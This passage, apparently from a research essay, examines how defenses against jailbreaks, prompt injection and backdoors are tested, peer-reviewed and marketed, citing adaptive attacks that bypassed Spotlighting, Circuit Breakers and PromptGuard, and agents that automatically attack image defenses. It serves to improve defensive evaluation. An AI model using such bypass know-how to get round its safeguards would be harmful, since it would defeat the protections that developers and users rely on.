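The self-reminder paper's dates give an indirect clue to what changed during review. The journal received the manuscript on May 19, 2023, and accepted it on October 28. The version of GPT-4 in the main test dates from June 13, and Llama 2 came out in July, so Xie's team must have added both results after submitting the paper. It is unclear from the dates whether a referee requested them, or whether the first version included the two adaptive attacks. The team spent at least some of those five months running the same 580 jailbreaks on more models. In that time, it could also have used an automated search to rewrite the jailbreaks until they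 got past the reminder.

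## Is the venue the cause of weak testing?

The venue probably has some influence on how well authors test a defense, but the evidence isn't yet enough to separate its effect from other causes. The best sign of a venue effect is that 67% of backdoor defense papers at security conferences considered an adaptive attacker, compared with 55% at machine-learning conferences. That gap could also come from differences in authors or research problems, or from chance.

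A venue's reviewers can raise the standard of its papers by making authors run stronger attacks or by rejecting papers with weak ones. Rejection alone doesn't improve any test, since the authors can send the same paper to another conference.

### Attackers choose their targets

A list of broken defenses can't give a failure rate, because it leaves out the defenses nobody attacked. For any venue,

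share known to be broken = share attacked × share of those attacked that failed

Suppose two venues each publish 100 defenses. Outsiders attack 40 from the first venue and break 36. They attack only five from the second and break all five. The first venue has about seven times as many broken defenses, although its defenses did slightly better under attack. The defenses nobody attacked could all be sound or all be broken, so the true failure rate is between 36% and 96% at the first venue and between 5% and 100% at the second. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell from the counts which venue's defenses fail more often.

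Real attackers do consider where a defense was published. Carlini has offered a dinner to anyone who breaks an image defense before he does, but only for defenses published at the four top security conferences, which gives people a reason to look there. Working code matters too, and Carlini, Rando and their colleagues could run only 46 of the 211 image defenses they collected. Attackers probably also prefer well-known defenses, since breaking one makes a more interesting paper. Journal defenses may be overlooked for the same reasons, so one with no published break may never have been attacked.

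Athalye's team avoided this problem in 2018 by examining every ICLR defense that met a fixed rule. If somebody had applied the same rule to that year's security conferences, readers could have compared the two failure rates, though the rates would probably have been based on very few papers.

### Who writes the papers

Security researchers may test defenses harder wherever they publish. A simple calculation shows that this could explain the whole gap between 67% and 55%. Suppose security researchers consider an adaptive attacker in 75% of their defense papers and machine-learning researchers do so in 50%, regardless of venue. Suppose also that security researchers write 70% of the defense papers at security conferences and 20% of those at machine-learning conferences. Then the shares are

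security conferences: 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 50% = 67.5%

machine-learning conferences: 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 50% = 55%

The inputs are invented, but they aren't far-fetched, and they reproduce the measured gap with no venue effect at all.

Some researchers publish at both machine learning and security conferences. Carlini co-wrote the 2020 study that broke thirteen defenses, published at NeurIPS, and the 2025 re-test of twelve, published at USENIX Security. A fairer comparison would use defense papers by the same team at different venues. If the team tests its defenses equally well everywhere, the venue probably has little effect on how well they are tested.

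Even that comparison has a weakness, because authors choose where to submit. A team with a thorough adaptive attack may pick a security conference because it expects the reviewers to value the attack, and send its less thorough work elsewhere. The conference would then attract well-tested papers without changing how anyone tests.

### Some defenses are harder to test

Weak testing may be due more to the problem being studied than to the venue. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that adversarial problems involving language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the older ones involving images.

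An attacker is usually allowed to give a language model any text, and in some studies can also retrain the model. Some researchers try to build open models that resist retraining for harmful purposes. To test such a model, evaluators have to search over changes to its weights, and Rando and colleagues note that this space often has 1,000 times as many dimensions as the input.

Evaluators also lose some of their usual controls. A backdoor experiment normally compares a poisoned model with one trained on clean data, but a single training run of a large language model can cost millions of dollars. When an AI model judges whether an attack succeeded, a defense can filter answers with a similar model, or even the same one. The defense then blocks the answers that the judge would have counted as harmful and gets a perfect score.

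Rando's team also discusses more optimistic views. One is that preventing jailbreaks might be simpler than making a classifier robust, because a model should never give instructions for building explosives, whereas a classifier has to give every label in the right circumstances. The team replies that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Another is that several imperfect safeguards together may be good enough. The team accepts that layered systems have protected users, but warns that outsiders can't test a system properly when its developer keeps the layers secret and keeps changing them. It also grants that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but distinguishes this from resisting the worst attacks.

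Differences in how hard defenses are to test could easily distort a comparison of venues. If one conference publishes mostly language-model defenses and another mostly image defenses, the first conference's evaluations may look careless only because its defenses are harder to test. A fair comparison therefore has to match defenses by topic and year.

The difficulty of the problem explains why a serious test might miss a weakness, but it is a poor explanation for not attempting such a test. Abad's audit of backdoor defenses mostly covers work on small images, where experiments take little compute, yet about 42% of the papers didn't consider an adaptive attacker.

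### How busy are the reviewers?

Submissions to machine-learning conferences have grown rapidly. NeurIPS received 21,575 main-track submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020 (*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, NeurIPS, 2025). ICML grew even faster, from 6,538 submissions in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026).

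Individual reviewers are busier at security conferences than at machine learning conferences. ICML had 17,886 reviewers in 2026, so at its minimum of three reviews per paper, each had to write about four. At a recent NDSS Symposium, 167 committee members wrote 3,629 reviews, or almost 22 each. If overwork were the main cause of weak testing, security conferences should have had the weaker tests.

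Expertise is a more plausible explanation. A conference that needs 20,000 reviewers can't be as selective as one that needs 167. The NeurIPS chairs acknowledge that recruiting on this scale makes less experienced people more likely to handle a paper, and that even experienced reviewers may struggle with new topics. They also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end an exchange with the authors, while staying critical or silent in private discussion. A reviewer who asks for an adaptive attack could drop the request for the same reason.

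A small difference in reviewers' expertise could greatly affect whether anyone objects to a weak evaluation. Suppose four reviewers read a defense paper with no adaptive attack, and each independently has a 10% chance of objecting. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If each reviewer's chance is 40%, the chance of at least one objection rises to 87%. No source here measures the individual chances for defense papers. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a deliberately planted flaw. Many planted flaws are subtle, however, and an expert should spot a missing adaptive attack more easily.

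Not all security reviewers are experts in attacking AI either. ACM CCS warns authors that any committee member may have to review any paper, and many members work on other parts of computer security.

There is also evidence against a general decline in reviewing. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (*Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, 2026) scored reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and a reviewing system for language-processing conferences. They measured how much information each review contained, how easily authors could act on it, and how closely it referred to the paper. Median quality did not consistently fall over time. But a review can score well on all three measures even if the reviewer didn't notice that a defense was tested only against weak attacks.

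### How much depends on luck?

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the 2014 experiment, in which the program chairs randomly split the reviewers into two groups and had both groups review about 170 of the 1,678 submissions. The groups disagreed on about a quarter of the papers they both reviewed.

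Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees made opposite recommendations on 203, or 23%. Each accepted about 22.7% of the papers, so if both had decided at random they would have disagreed on

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 ≈ 35%

The committees did better than chance, but one would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. It also accepted 14.9% of the papers that the other rejected. A team with a poorly tested defense therefore has some chance of getting it accepted by submitting it again.

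Most of these disagreements don't seem to have been about serious errors. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless somebody found a "fatal flaw." The organizers rejected four papers for that reason, and in two other cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. The other disagreements were probably more about how interesting or important a paper was.

Reviewers agreed much less on which papers needed an ethics review. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about which papers to flag. Reviewers who have no rule about adaptive attacks may be just as inconsistent in asking for them.

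Growth in submissions doesn't appear to have made decisions much more random. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores to simulate second committees for ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. The estimated disagreement rate was 20% to 25%, with no robust trend, while submissions grew about 24-fold. When Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers, it underestimated disagreement, predicting 21.9% when the actual figure was 26.6%.

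Standards can also vary within one conference. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, studied 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. Among papers with an average score near 5, ICLR accepted 53% of those in the five most favored topics and 7% of those in the five least favored. The typical difference between two topics at that score was much smaller, about six percentage points in 2026. Xu and colleagues can't tell whether the differences were justified, and they didn't single out security. But different groups of reviewers handle different topics, so whether ICLR accepts a defense paper may depend more on which group reviews it than on the conference's general rules.

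All these measurements come from machine-learning and language-processing conferences, so they can't show whether security reviewers are more consistent. Even consistent reviewing can lack rigor, since two committees can agree to accept the same badly tested defense.

### Do security reviewers prefer attacks?

Security conferences may be strict about defenses, or their reviewers may prefer attack papers. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Youqian Zhang sorted the papers cited by 16 surveys of AI security and privacy research into attacks and defenses. After removing duplicates, Zhang had 1,162 papers, 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses. The next table leaves out preprints and papers from other kinds of venue.

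| Where the cited papers appeared | Attack papers | Defense papers | Attacks per defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |

All four leading security conferences publish more attack papers than defense papers, from 1.95 attack papers per defense paper at CCS to 3.50 at USENIX Security. NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI all publish slightly more defense papers. The AI group also includes computer vision conferences with much higher ratios of attacks to defenses than any security conference, such as ECCV at 17. Research topic clearly affects the ratio, regardless of what reviewers prefer.

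Zhang argues that the field holds defenses to a stricter standard than attacks. An attack paper needs one success, perhaps against one version of one model under favorable conditions. For example, attacks that reconstruct private training data from a model's updates often work best when each update comes from a single example. A defense has to work across many models and attacks without making the system slower or less useful, and a later attack can discredit it. Each new model gives attackers a new target and an easy claim to novelty, while a defense may require expensive changes to hardware or a live product.

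This argument is right about the claims the two kinds of paper make. It is less convincing about what reviewers demand, because reviewers at every leading conference have accepted defenses that were not tested against an adaptive attack. They may be strict about other things, such as the number of datasets or the loss of accuracy.

Zhang discusses two objections. The first is that a field has to understand how systems fail before it can protect them, so a surplus of attacks may be healthy. Zhang accepts this for new areas but points out that the surplus grew between 2017 and 2022, when the field was already maturing. The second is that useful defenses exist and the hard part is getting them into products. Zhang partly agrees but answers that other researchers can't examine or build on protections that companies keep private.

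A ratio of published papers can't reveal why there are fewer defenses. It depends on four numbers:

attacks per defense = (attacks submitted × their acceptance rate) / (defenses submitted × their acceptance rate)

Suppose a conference receives 420 attack papers and 200 defense papers and accepts 20% of each. It publishes 84 attacks and 40 defenses, a ratio of 2.1, and its reviewers treat both kinds equally. If it instead receives 300 of each and accepts 21% of the attacks and 10% of the defenses, the ratio is again 2.1. In this second case, the reviewers might have rejected defenses because the tests were weak, or because they found attacks more exciting. Only the first reason would make the published defenses more trustworthy.

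Zhang's data contain no submissions or rejections, and they depend on which papers the survey writers chose to cite. One survey of attacks supplied 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers, and one survey of defenses with mathematical proofs supplied 162 defense papers and 19 attack papers. Before Zhang removed duplicates, these two surveys together accounted for 24% of attack citations and 30% of defense citations.

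Reporting a new attack doesn't guarantee acceptance at a security conference. In *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, mohannadcse, a member of the 2026 program committee for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes reviewing 20 papers, of which the conference accepted two. Many of the rejected papers reported previously unknown vulnerabilities but read like technical write-ups. One reviewer's experience can't establish how often attack papers are accepted. Acceptance rates for attack and defense papers would be far more useful, and researchers could calculate them for ICLR, which publishes its rejected submissions.

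### A study that could separate the causes

The most informative study would attack a random sample of defenses without telling the attackers where each had appeared. It could work like this:

1. List every defense from the chosen security conferences, machine-learning conferences and journals over a few years, along with preprints that no venue accepted within two years.
2. Group the defenses by topic and year, and draw the same number at random from each type of venue within each group.
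3. Remove the authors' names and the venue from the paper and code. Attackers may recognize some defenses anyway, so ask them afterwards to guess the venue.
4. Assign attackers to defenses at random, with the same working time and computing budget for each. They must stay within the stated threat model, and the designers get a chance to check the result.
5. Rebuild defenses whose code doesn't run, or at least report them separately. If the researchers dropped them, the sample would again favor defenses that are easy to attack.
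6. Have other experts, who also don't know the venue, grade the original test.

The main result should be how many percentage points the original paper overstated the defense's effectiveness by. Counting broken defenses would be of little use if nearly all of them fail, as in the re-test of twelve.

Researchers would need about 255 papers from each type of conference to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in adaptive testing if the true rates are 67% and 55%. Measuring overstatement could take fewer papers. If overstatement varies between defenses with a standard deviation of 30 points, about 63 defenses per group would be enough to detect an average difference of 15 points. Attacking 126 defenses by hand would take years, but AI agents can now do much of the setup and some of the searching.

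The possible causes predict different results:

| Main cause | What the researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Attackers' choice of targets | Lists of breaks differ by venue, but the random sample doesn't |
| Topic or difficulty | The gap disappears after matching by topic and year |
| Authors | The same team tests equally well at every venue |
| Reviewers who demand better tests | Tests improve between submission and publication |
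| Reviewers who reject weak tests | Rejected defenses had weaker tests than accepted ones when the authors submitted them |

The last two rows require both the original submissions and the published papers. ICML now publishes the originals of accepted papers, and early preprints could replace some of the missing originals at other venues.

Even a matched sample can't fully separate a venue's effect from differences among the authors who choose it, so the best evidence would come from an experiment inside a conference. ICML showed in 2026 that this is feasible by randomly assigning some papers and reviewers to one of two policies on using language models. Acceptance rates were almost the same under the two policies, at 27.0% and 26.5%. A conference could pick half of its defense submissions at random and give each an extra reviewer who has broken defenses before. Outside attackers would then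 test the accepted defenses from both halves.

The organizers would have to check what the extra reviewers did. In the ICML survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the stricter policy admitted using a language model despite the ban. Reviewers could also ignore an instruction to ask for an adaptive attack, and the experiment would then make expert review look less effective than it is.

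## How does a defense paper become evidence that a deployed system is safe?

A company choosing a defense is more likely to read a product page than a conference paper, so it matters how much of the original result the page keeps. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues bypassed Spotlighting, Circuit Breakers and PromptGuard, three defenses that companies promote to their customers. Company documents tended to omit the model versions and test details given in the papers, though some kept the important warnings.

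### Spotlighting

Spotlighting is Microsoft's method for helping a language model tell a user's instructions from outside text. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, by Hines, Lopez and colleagues, describes three versions. Delimiting puts markers before and after the outside text, datamarking puts a special character between its words, and encoding converts all of it to a code such as base64, which strong models can read.

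The Spotlighting paper's abstract reports that the defense cut the attack success rate from more than 50% to below 2%, with minimal effect on the model's performance on ordinary tasks. The test used 1,000 synthetic documents, each telling the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. An attack counted as a success only if it took over the whole answer. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both from June 2023, and the older text-davinci-003.

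On GPT-3.5 Turbo, no single version met both parts of that claim. Datamarking did no harm to ordinary tasks, but attacks still succeeded 3.1% of the time when the model summarized documents and 8% when it answered questions about them. Encoding lowered those rates to 0% and 1.8% but made the model much worse at ordinary tasks. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended encoding only for the strongest models, such as GPT-4.

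They also considered adaptive attackers, telling readers to assume that an attacker has seen the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). They advised against delimiting because such an attacker could copy the markers. For datamarking, they suggested choosing a random marker for each request. If the marker were five characters drawn from a set of 30, an attacker would have a 1 in 24 million chance of guessing it. But a secret marker helps only if the model obeys the warning that comes with it, and the team didn't test any of this against an adaptive attacker.

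Microsoft's later accounts of Spotlighting differ widely. In a blog post about AI guardrails, Microsoft gave a different pair of figures from the paper's and described no test. When Spotlighting became a preview feature of Prompt Shields, the company's filter for malicious prompts, Microsoft repeated the paper's figures and told developers they could "confidently deploy agents in enterprise environments." But in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (July 2025), Microsoft wrote that Spotlighting only makes an attack less likely, and that the company does not rely on its "ability to block all prompt injections."

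| Document | Attack success rate | Models | Describes the test? | Warns that Spotlighting can fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper by Hines and colleagues | Over 50% → below 2% | Three named versions | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft, post on guardrails | Over 20% → "below the threshold of detection" | None named | No | No |
| Microsoft, product announcement | Over 50% → below 2% | "GPT-family models" | No | No |
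| Microsoft, July 2025 account | No figure | None named | No | Yes |

In the product announcement, Microsoft also says the product can detect suspicious instructions and block them before they reach the model. Hines and colleagues never tested Spotlighting for this. They altered the outside text and measured whether the model still followed the instructions in it, so the 2% figure doesn't measure detection.

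According to Microsoft's documentation, the deployed version of Spotlighting uses base64 encoding, and customers have to switch it on. A customer who has bought Prompt Shields may therefore not be using Spotlighting. Customers who do use it still need to check that their own model can handle encoded text.

Nasr and colleagues describe the version they attacked in the later re-test as one that adds delimiters, which the designers had already advised against. Their 99% success rate is strong evidence against delimiting, but it doesn't measure how well the base64 version works. It would be unfair to blame Microsoft for omitting the re-test from the July 2025 account, which came out earlier, or from the product announcement, which has no date.

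### Circuit Breakers

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, took part in the research on Circuit Breakers. In its review of 2024, it reported that contestants in a jailbreaking competition needed twenty thousand attempts to defeat a model trained with the method, and that NeurIPS had accepted the paper.

Twenty thousand attempts is a lot for people typing by hand, but a program making one attempt per second would finish in under six hours. A customer also can't learn from the number how skilled the contestants were, what they knew about the defense, or whether others could reuse the attack that finally worked. In the 2025 re-test, an automated attack tailored to Circuit Breakers succeeded every time.

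Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security tools, released code and models for the method in July 2024. Outsiders began to examine them within days. On July 15, *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (mikes, 2024) questioned whether the method preserved a model's usefulness, since it seemed to increase refusals of harmless prompts. Gray Swan (2024) announced its public launch the next day.

*Embrace the Future of Secure AI with Cygnet*, Gray Swan's sales page for its language model, advertises "unparalleled safety and security" and urges customers to "deploy with confidence," but also concedes that no model is absolutely safe, especially under attack. The page mentions "state-of-the-art techniques" without naming Circuit Breakers. Cygnet may well have other protections, so breaking Circuit Breakers doesn't show that Cygnet is broken.

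Gray Swan's page *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field* is harder to defend. The company tells customers there that its research powers its "most advanced protection," and lists Circuit Breakers as the "first adversarially robust alignment technique." The page still included that description on November 30, 2026, more than a year after the re-test, and didn't mention any break. Lists of achievements rarely include caveats, but a customer who read only this page would come away with a false belief about the method.

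### PromptGuard and LlamaFirewall

Meta announced LlamaFirewall as a tool to "detect and prevent AI system risks." It includes the second version of PromptGuard, Meta's filter for malicious text.

*Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, posted by the user hipocap, is a copy of Meta's model card, which describes the model's uses, tests and limits. In a private benchmark, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 97.5% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts. On AgentDojo, it prevented 81.2% of attacks with a 3% loss in usefulness. Meta puts the AgentDojo result under a heading that begins "Real-world," although AgentDojo is a simulated environment and its standard attacks are fixed. Meta also warns in the card that attackers may develop ways around the classifier.

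The most misleading word was already in Meta's technical document before any salesperson or journalist summarized it. Outsiders also can't reproduce the 97.5% result because the benchmark is private.

*Cybersecurity for Agents*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that LlamaFirewall as a whole cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%. Besides PromptGuard, LlamaFirewall includes a check for signs that an agent has abandoned its user's task. Nasr and colleagues attacked PromptGuard alone, so their 94% success rate doesn't refute the 1.7% figure, but that figure also doesn't show how well LlamaFirewall withstands adaptive attackers.

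The warning about such attackers still appears in some places but not in others. Microsoft's catalogue of AI models reproduces *Prompt Guard 86M*, Meta's card for the first version, including the statement that the classifier "is not immune to adaptive attacks." The card explains that this is because anyone can download the model and practice against it. On a shorter page for developers, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta tells users to move to the second version and links to the full card, but the page itself had no such warning in August 2026. Copying a whole document seems to preserve the limitations it states better than summarizing it does.

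Many systems may still run the older classifier. In September 2026, Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, showed about 4.5 million downloads for the first version, Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*. Automated systems can download the same model many times, so the number of users is probably far smaller. Because the first version caught only 21.2% of jailbreaks at the 1% false alarm rate in Meta's private benchmark, it makes sense to check which version a product contains.

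### Do broken defenses go on being cited as working?

Some outdated claims about defenses persist. Examples include Gray Swan's research page and the 2025 survey of face verification, which still presented a broken image defense as effective. These two examples don't show how often this happens.

To measure how often papers still present a defense as working after it has been broken, researchers would have to read the sentences around each citation and compare the share that do so before and after the break. Citation counts wouldn't be enough, because a paper may legitimately cite a broken defense as a target, a baseline or a piece of history. Researchers would also need to allow time for news of the break to spread, since a paper that appears a month later was probably finished before the break.

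Companies and nonprofits use prestige to promote defenses. Gray Swan puts the name of a conference or news outlet beside each item in its list, and for Circuit Breakers it chose Forbes over NeurIPS. The Center for AI Safety mentioned NeurIPS right after mentioning the twenty thousand attempts. These examples don't show whether prestige makes readers slower to accept that a defense has been broken. They also don't show the effect of journal prestige, because none of the three defenses reached customers through a science journal.

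Press coverage could help or hurt. It spreads the original claim to people who will never see the correction, but a famous defense also attracts more attackers, and the press is more likely to report a break.

### What NIST does with published defenses

A buyer might take a mention in government guidance as an endorsement. Vassilev and colleagues include spotlighting and the first version of Prompt Guard among the possible mitigations in NIST's catalogue, which came out seven months before the re-test. They give no success rates, so readers have no figure to quote out of context.

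Alongside the list, they warn that current mitigations don't fully protect against every attack technique. They add that an evaluation measures a model's weaknesses only at one moment and may miss what an attacker with more time, money or luck would find. They want the designers of a defense to try to break it themselves.

The catalogue is less useful for choosing a defense because it doesn't distinguish mitigations that have survived adaptive attacks from those that nobody has seriously attacked. By design, it also leaves the organizations that use AI to decide what risk is acceptable.

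A developer can use a defense paper in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper can support one step of the argument if the developer doesn't just cite it but also shows that its result carries over to the system in question.

Developers can also make the safety case depend less on the defense. Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing applications on the assumption that prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted text. Microsoft goes slightly further in its customer guidance and recommends treating indirect prompt injection as inevitable. If the rest of the system limits what a hijacked model can do, the safety case can still hold after an attacker gets past the filter.

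### From a research result to assurance

Suppose a bank wants an AI assistant to read customers' emails and draft replies, and its supplier offers the Spotlighting paper as assurance, meaning evidence that the deployed system will resist attack. The paper supports the idea that marking outside text can help, but the bank would need much more evidence before relying on that defense.

The first requirement is to test the system the bank will run, with the same model version, settings, filters and tools. A new version of a model can be much easier to attack than the old one, as happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The bank's assistant will also read real emails and may be able to look up accounts, whereas the paper's models only had to avoid repeating a keyword.

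The test also needs a stated attacker budget, including how many attempts the attackers made, how long they worked, what they knew about the defense, and whether they could practice on a private copy. A result such as "No successful attack in two weeks by three experts with full access to the code" lets the bank compare those attackers with the criminals it expects to face, which it can't do from "below 2%" alone.

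After deployment, somebody has to watch for attacks and be able to respond. Microsoft sends alerts from Prompt Shields to its Defender security product, so staff can see a detected injection alongside other suspicious events. To find attacks the filter misses, the bank would also need records of what the assistant did, such as which accounts it opened after reading a message.

The evidence should also expire. A reasonable rule would be to repeat the test after a fixed period, or sooner if the supplier changes the model, the bank gives the assistant a new tool, or researchers publish a relevant attack. Under that rule, a supplier relying on PromptGuard would have had to repeat the test in October 2025.

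Finally, the bank needs to know what happens when the defense fails. For example, after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could leak private data through image links, Microsoft blocked that route outright and looked for similar ones. Microsoft also lets Copilot in Outlook draft an email but requires the user to approve and send it. Both measures still work when the model follows an injected instruction, although a hurried user may approve a bad draft.

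### The case for partial defenses

A defense that a determined expert can bypass may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful, though limited, because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar case for testing before deployment, since closing off the easier attacks can raise the effort required beyond what many attackers are willing or able to make.

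The LlamaFirewall figures give a rough idea of the benefit. If each attempt succeeded independently 17.6% of the time, an attacker would need four attempts for a better than even chance of succeeding. At 1.7%, the attacker would need 41. Forty-one malicious emails are much easier to notice than four. However, real attempts aren't independent, and some attackers can practice on a private copy of the system.

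The value of a partial defense depends on who is attacking. Suppose 990 people copy attacks from the internet and ten experts write their own, and a filter stops 90% of the copied attacks but only 10% of the experts'. Successful attacks fall from 1,000 to 108. But if each successful expert attack does 100 times as much damage as a copied one, total damage falls by only about half. The filter is still well worth installing, but a company that reported an 89% reduction in attacks would be exaggerating the protection.

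Once a skilled attacker publishes an attack that beats a popular filter, unskilled attackers can copy it too. A partial defense therefore needs updates, and its benefit may shrink quickly if the supplier is slow to provide them.

Adding layers helps to the extent that they fail on different attacks. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get through both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% get through when they miss the same attacks. Vassilev and colleagues warn that AI detectors may fail together with the models they monitor, and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues still worked when several guardrails were combined. A developer who cites several layers as evidence of safety should therefore attack them together, because multiplying their separate failure rates assumes that they fail independently, which nobody has shown.

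## Which reviewing norms would make defense claims more reliable?

The two norms most likely to help are requiring an adaptive attack and requiring code that an outsider can start attacking within an hour. The first makes designers look for weaknesses before they publish, and the second makes it easy for others to do so afterwards. The other proposals would each catch a narrower kind of mistake. Nobody appears to have tested any of these proposals in a controlled experiment at a conference, so the case for each rests mostly on past failures it would have exposed.

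### An adaptive attack with a stated budget

Reviewers could require adaptive tests, in which designers attack their own defense with full knowledge of how it works, and require them to report how much effort they spent. Many papers would have to change to meet this rule. Abad and colleagues list missing adaptive tests among the main gaps in how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses.

Designers need to state the attack budget because automated attacks vary widely in size. Nasr and colleagues mention a standard attack on language models that uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimize a 20-token string. The attack in the AutoDojo benchmark writes only six new injections per target.

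An evaluation that gives attacks a fair number of runs can still mislead if the attacks are weak. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its own attack and four earlier adaptive attacks the same number of runs against an agent based on GPT-4o mini. When DataFilter protected the agent, the best earlier attack succeeded 5.7% of the time and AutoDojo's succeeded 33.4% of the time. AutoDojo's attack had an advantage because it built on two of the earlier ones, but a real attacker could do the same. A designer who relied on the best earlier attack would have understated the risk by a factor of almost six.

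To catch weak attacks with little effort, Carlini and colleagues recommended in their 2019 guide that researchers try any new attack on a defense that others have already broken, or on a model they have broken on purpose. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the new defense is not evidence that the defense works.

Shared tools have made the basic experiments easier to run. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for jailbreak research, includes twelve attacks and seven datasets and records how much computing each run uses. Tailoring an attack to a new defense still takes human time. Nasr's team advises academics to spend some of that time attacking by hand, since the designers of a defense are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

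The main objection to requiring adaptive attacks is that designers want attacks on their own defenses to fail. In 2020, Tramèr's group broke thirteen defenses whose designers had generally already tried adaptive attacks. A requirement would therefore lead some papers that would otherwise have no adaptive attack to include a weak one. That is still an improvement, because reviewers can criticize an attack that the paper describes.

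Conferences probably shouldn't set a fixed minimum budget for attacks, because authors would soon treat it as enough. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense isn't secure if ordinary rented computers can defeat it in a day.

### Checks that need no expertise in attacks

Any careful reader can spot some bad results. For example, a reviewer who knew the gray-square argument could have questioned Sabre's results without running any code.

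The most widely useful check is to run the same attack on the model without the defense. This works for both chatbots and image classifiers. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense, so every defense tested against it on that model was bound to look excellent.

The 2019 guide has other checks that suit image defenses. Doubling the number of steps shouldn't make an attack more successful. If it does, the designers used too few steps. If a defense relies on random choices, fixing them to one value should let the attack succeed. If the attack still fails, it probably has some other fault.

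These checks require a few extra runs from the authors and a few minutes from the reviewer. They detect broken tests but do little to show that a test is good. An evaluation that uses the wrong attack can still pass all of them, and a reviewer with a completed checklist may stop thinking about what other attacks could work.

### Baselines that still stand

A new defense should have to beat the undefended model, a simple method, and a recent defense that nobody has broken.

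A missing baseline can hide a defense's weakness, as it did in *Privacy for Free*, which won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML in 2022. The paper claimed that models trained on a condensed version of a dataset protect the privacy of the original records. According to *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), Carlini, Feldman and Nasr later found that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline and did worse than a standard private training method. They also found that the paper's proof relied on assumptions it did not justify. The comparisons would have exposed the main problem even if no reviewer had noticed the fault in the proof.

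Running extra baselines can take a lot of work, mainly because so much old code no longer runs. A maintained list of defenses that have held up against attacks, with working code, would help. RobustBench already does this for image classifiers, and Abad and colleagues published their data on 183 backdoor papers in a file that others can extend.

Authors may fairly object that the best baseline keeps changing and that a small team can't rerun everything. A reasonable rule would fix the list of required baselines a few months before the deadline. Authors should still have to cite newer attacks that break a listed baseline, because a citation takes one sentence and a broken baseline can make the whole comparison worthless.

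### Code that a stranger can attack

Releasing code helps much less if an outsider needs a week to understand it. The 2019 guide recommends including installation instructions and a single command that runs the complete defense on one input. Designers tend instead to write code that evaluates thousands of inputs as fast as possible.

The interface for an image defense can be very small. An attacker needs a function that takes an image and returns the defended model's scores, along with the limit on changes to the image and some test images. For a chatbot, Nasr and colleagues want designers to make it easy for people to type prompts into the defended system, since human attackers still find weaknesses that automated attacks miss.

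This norm would have prevented the most common failure in re-testing, where the tester never gets to run an attack. Following it might take the authors a few days. The objection that easy access also helps criminals is weak for a research defense, because a method that works only while nobody can study it violates Kerckhoffs' principle. The objection is stronger for a company's product, but the company could instead give access to selected testers who are free to publish their results.

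### Automated attackers as a review tool

An AI agent could attack every submitted defense before reviewers decide. The best evidence on how well this would work comes from AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that Carlini, Rando and colleagues built from image defenses they could run.

The benchmark contains 51 defense implementations from real research code and 24 teaching versions from an online course, written as simply as possible. The agent receives the defense's code, a working image classifier, and 1,000 images. It must return altered images that stay within the limit on how much each may change. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half its accuracy on ordinary ones.

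General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses, so the team built an agent that works through four steps. The counts are for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the 51 real implementations.

1. Make the defended model accept an image and return scores. The agent managed this for 31.
2. Make it possible to calculate gradients through the whole defense. It managed 22.
3. Run a one-step attack, to check that the gradients point somewhere useful. This worked for 13.
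4. Extend this to an attack with many steps. This worked for 11.

The biggest losses came before any attack began. Agents did far better on the teaching versions, where the code was clean. The next table combines results from the March 2025 preprint and the ICML 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues.

| Attacker | Real defenses broken | Teaching versions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 75% |
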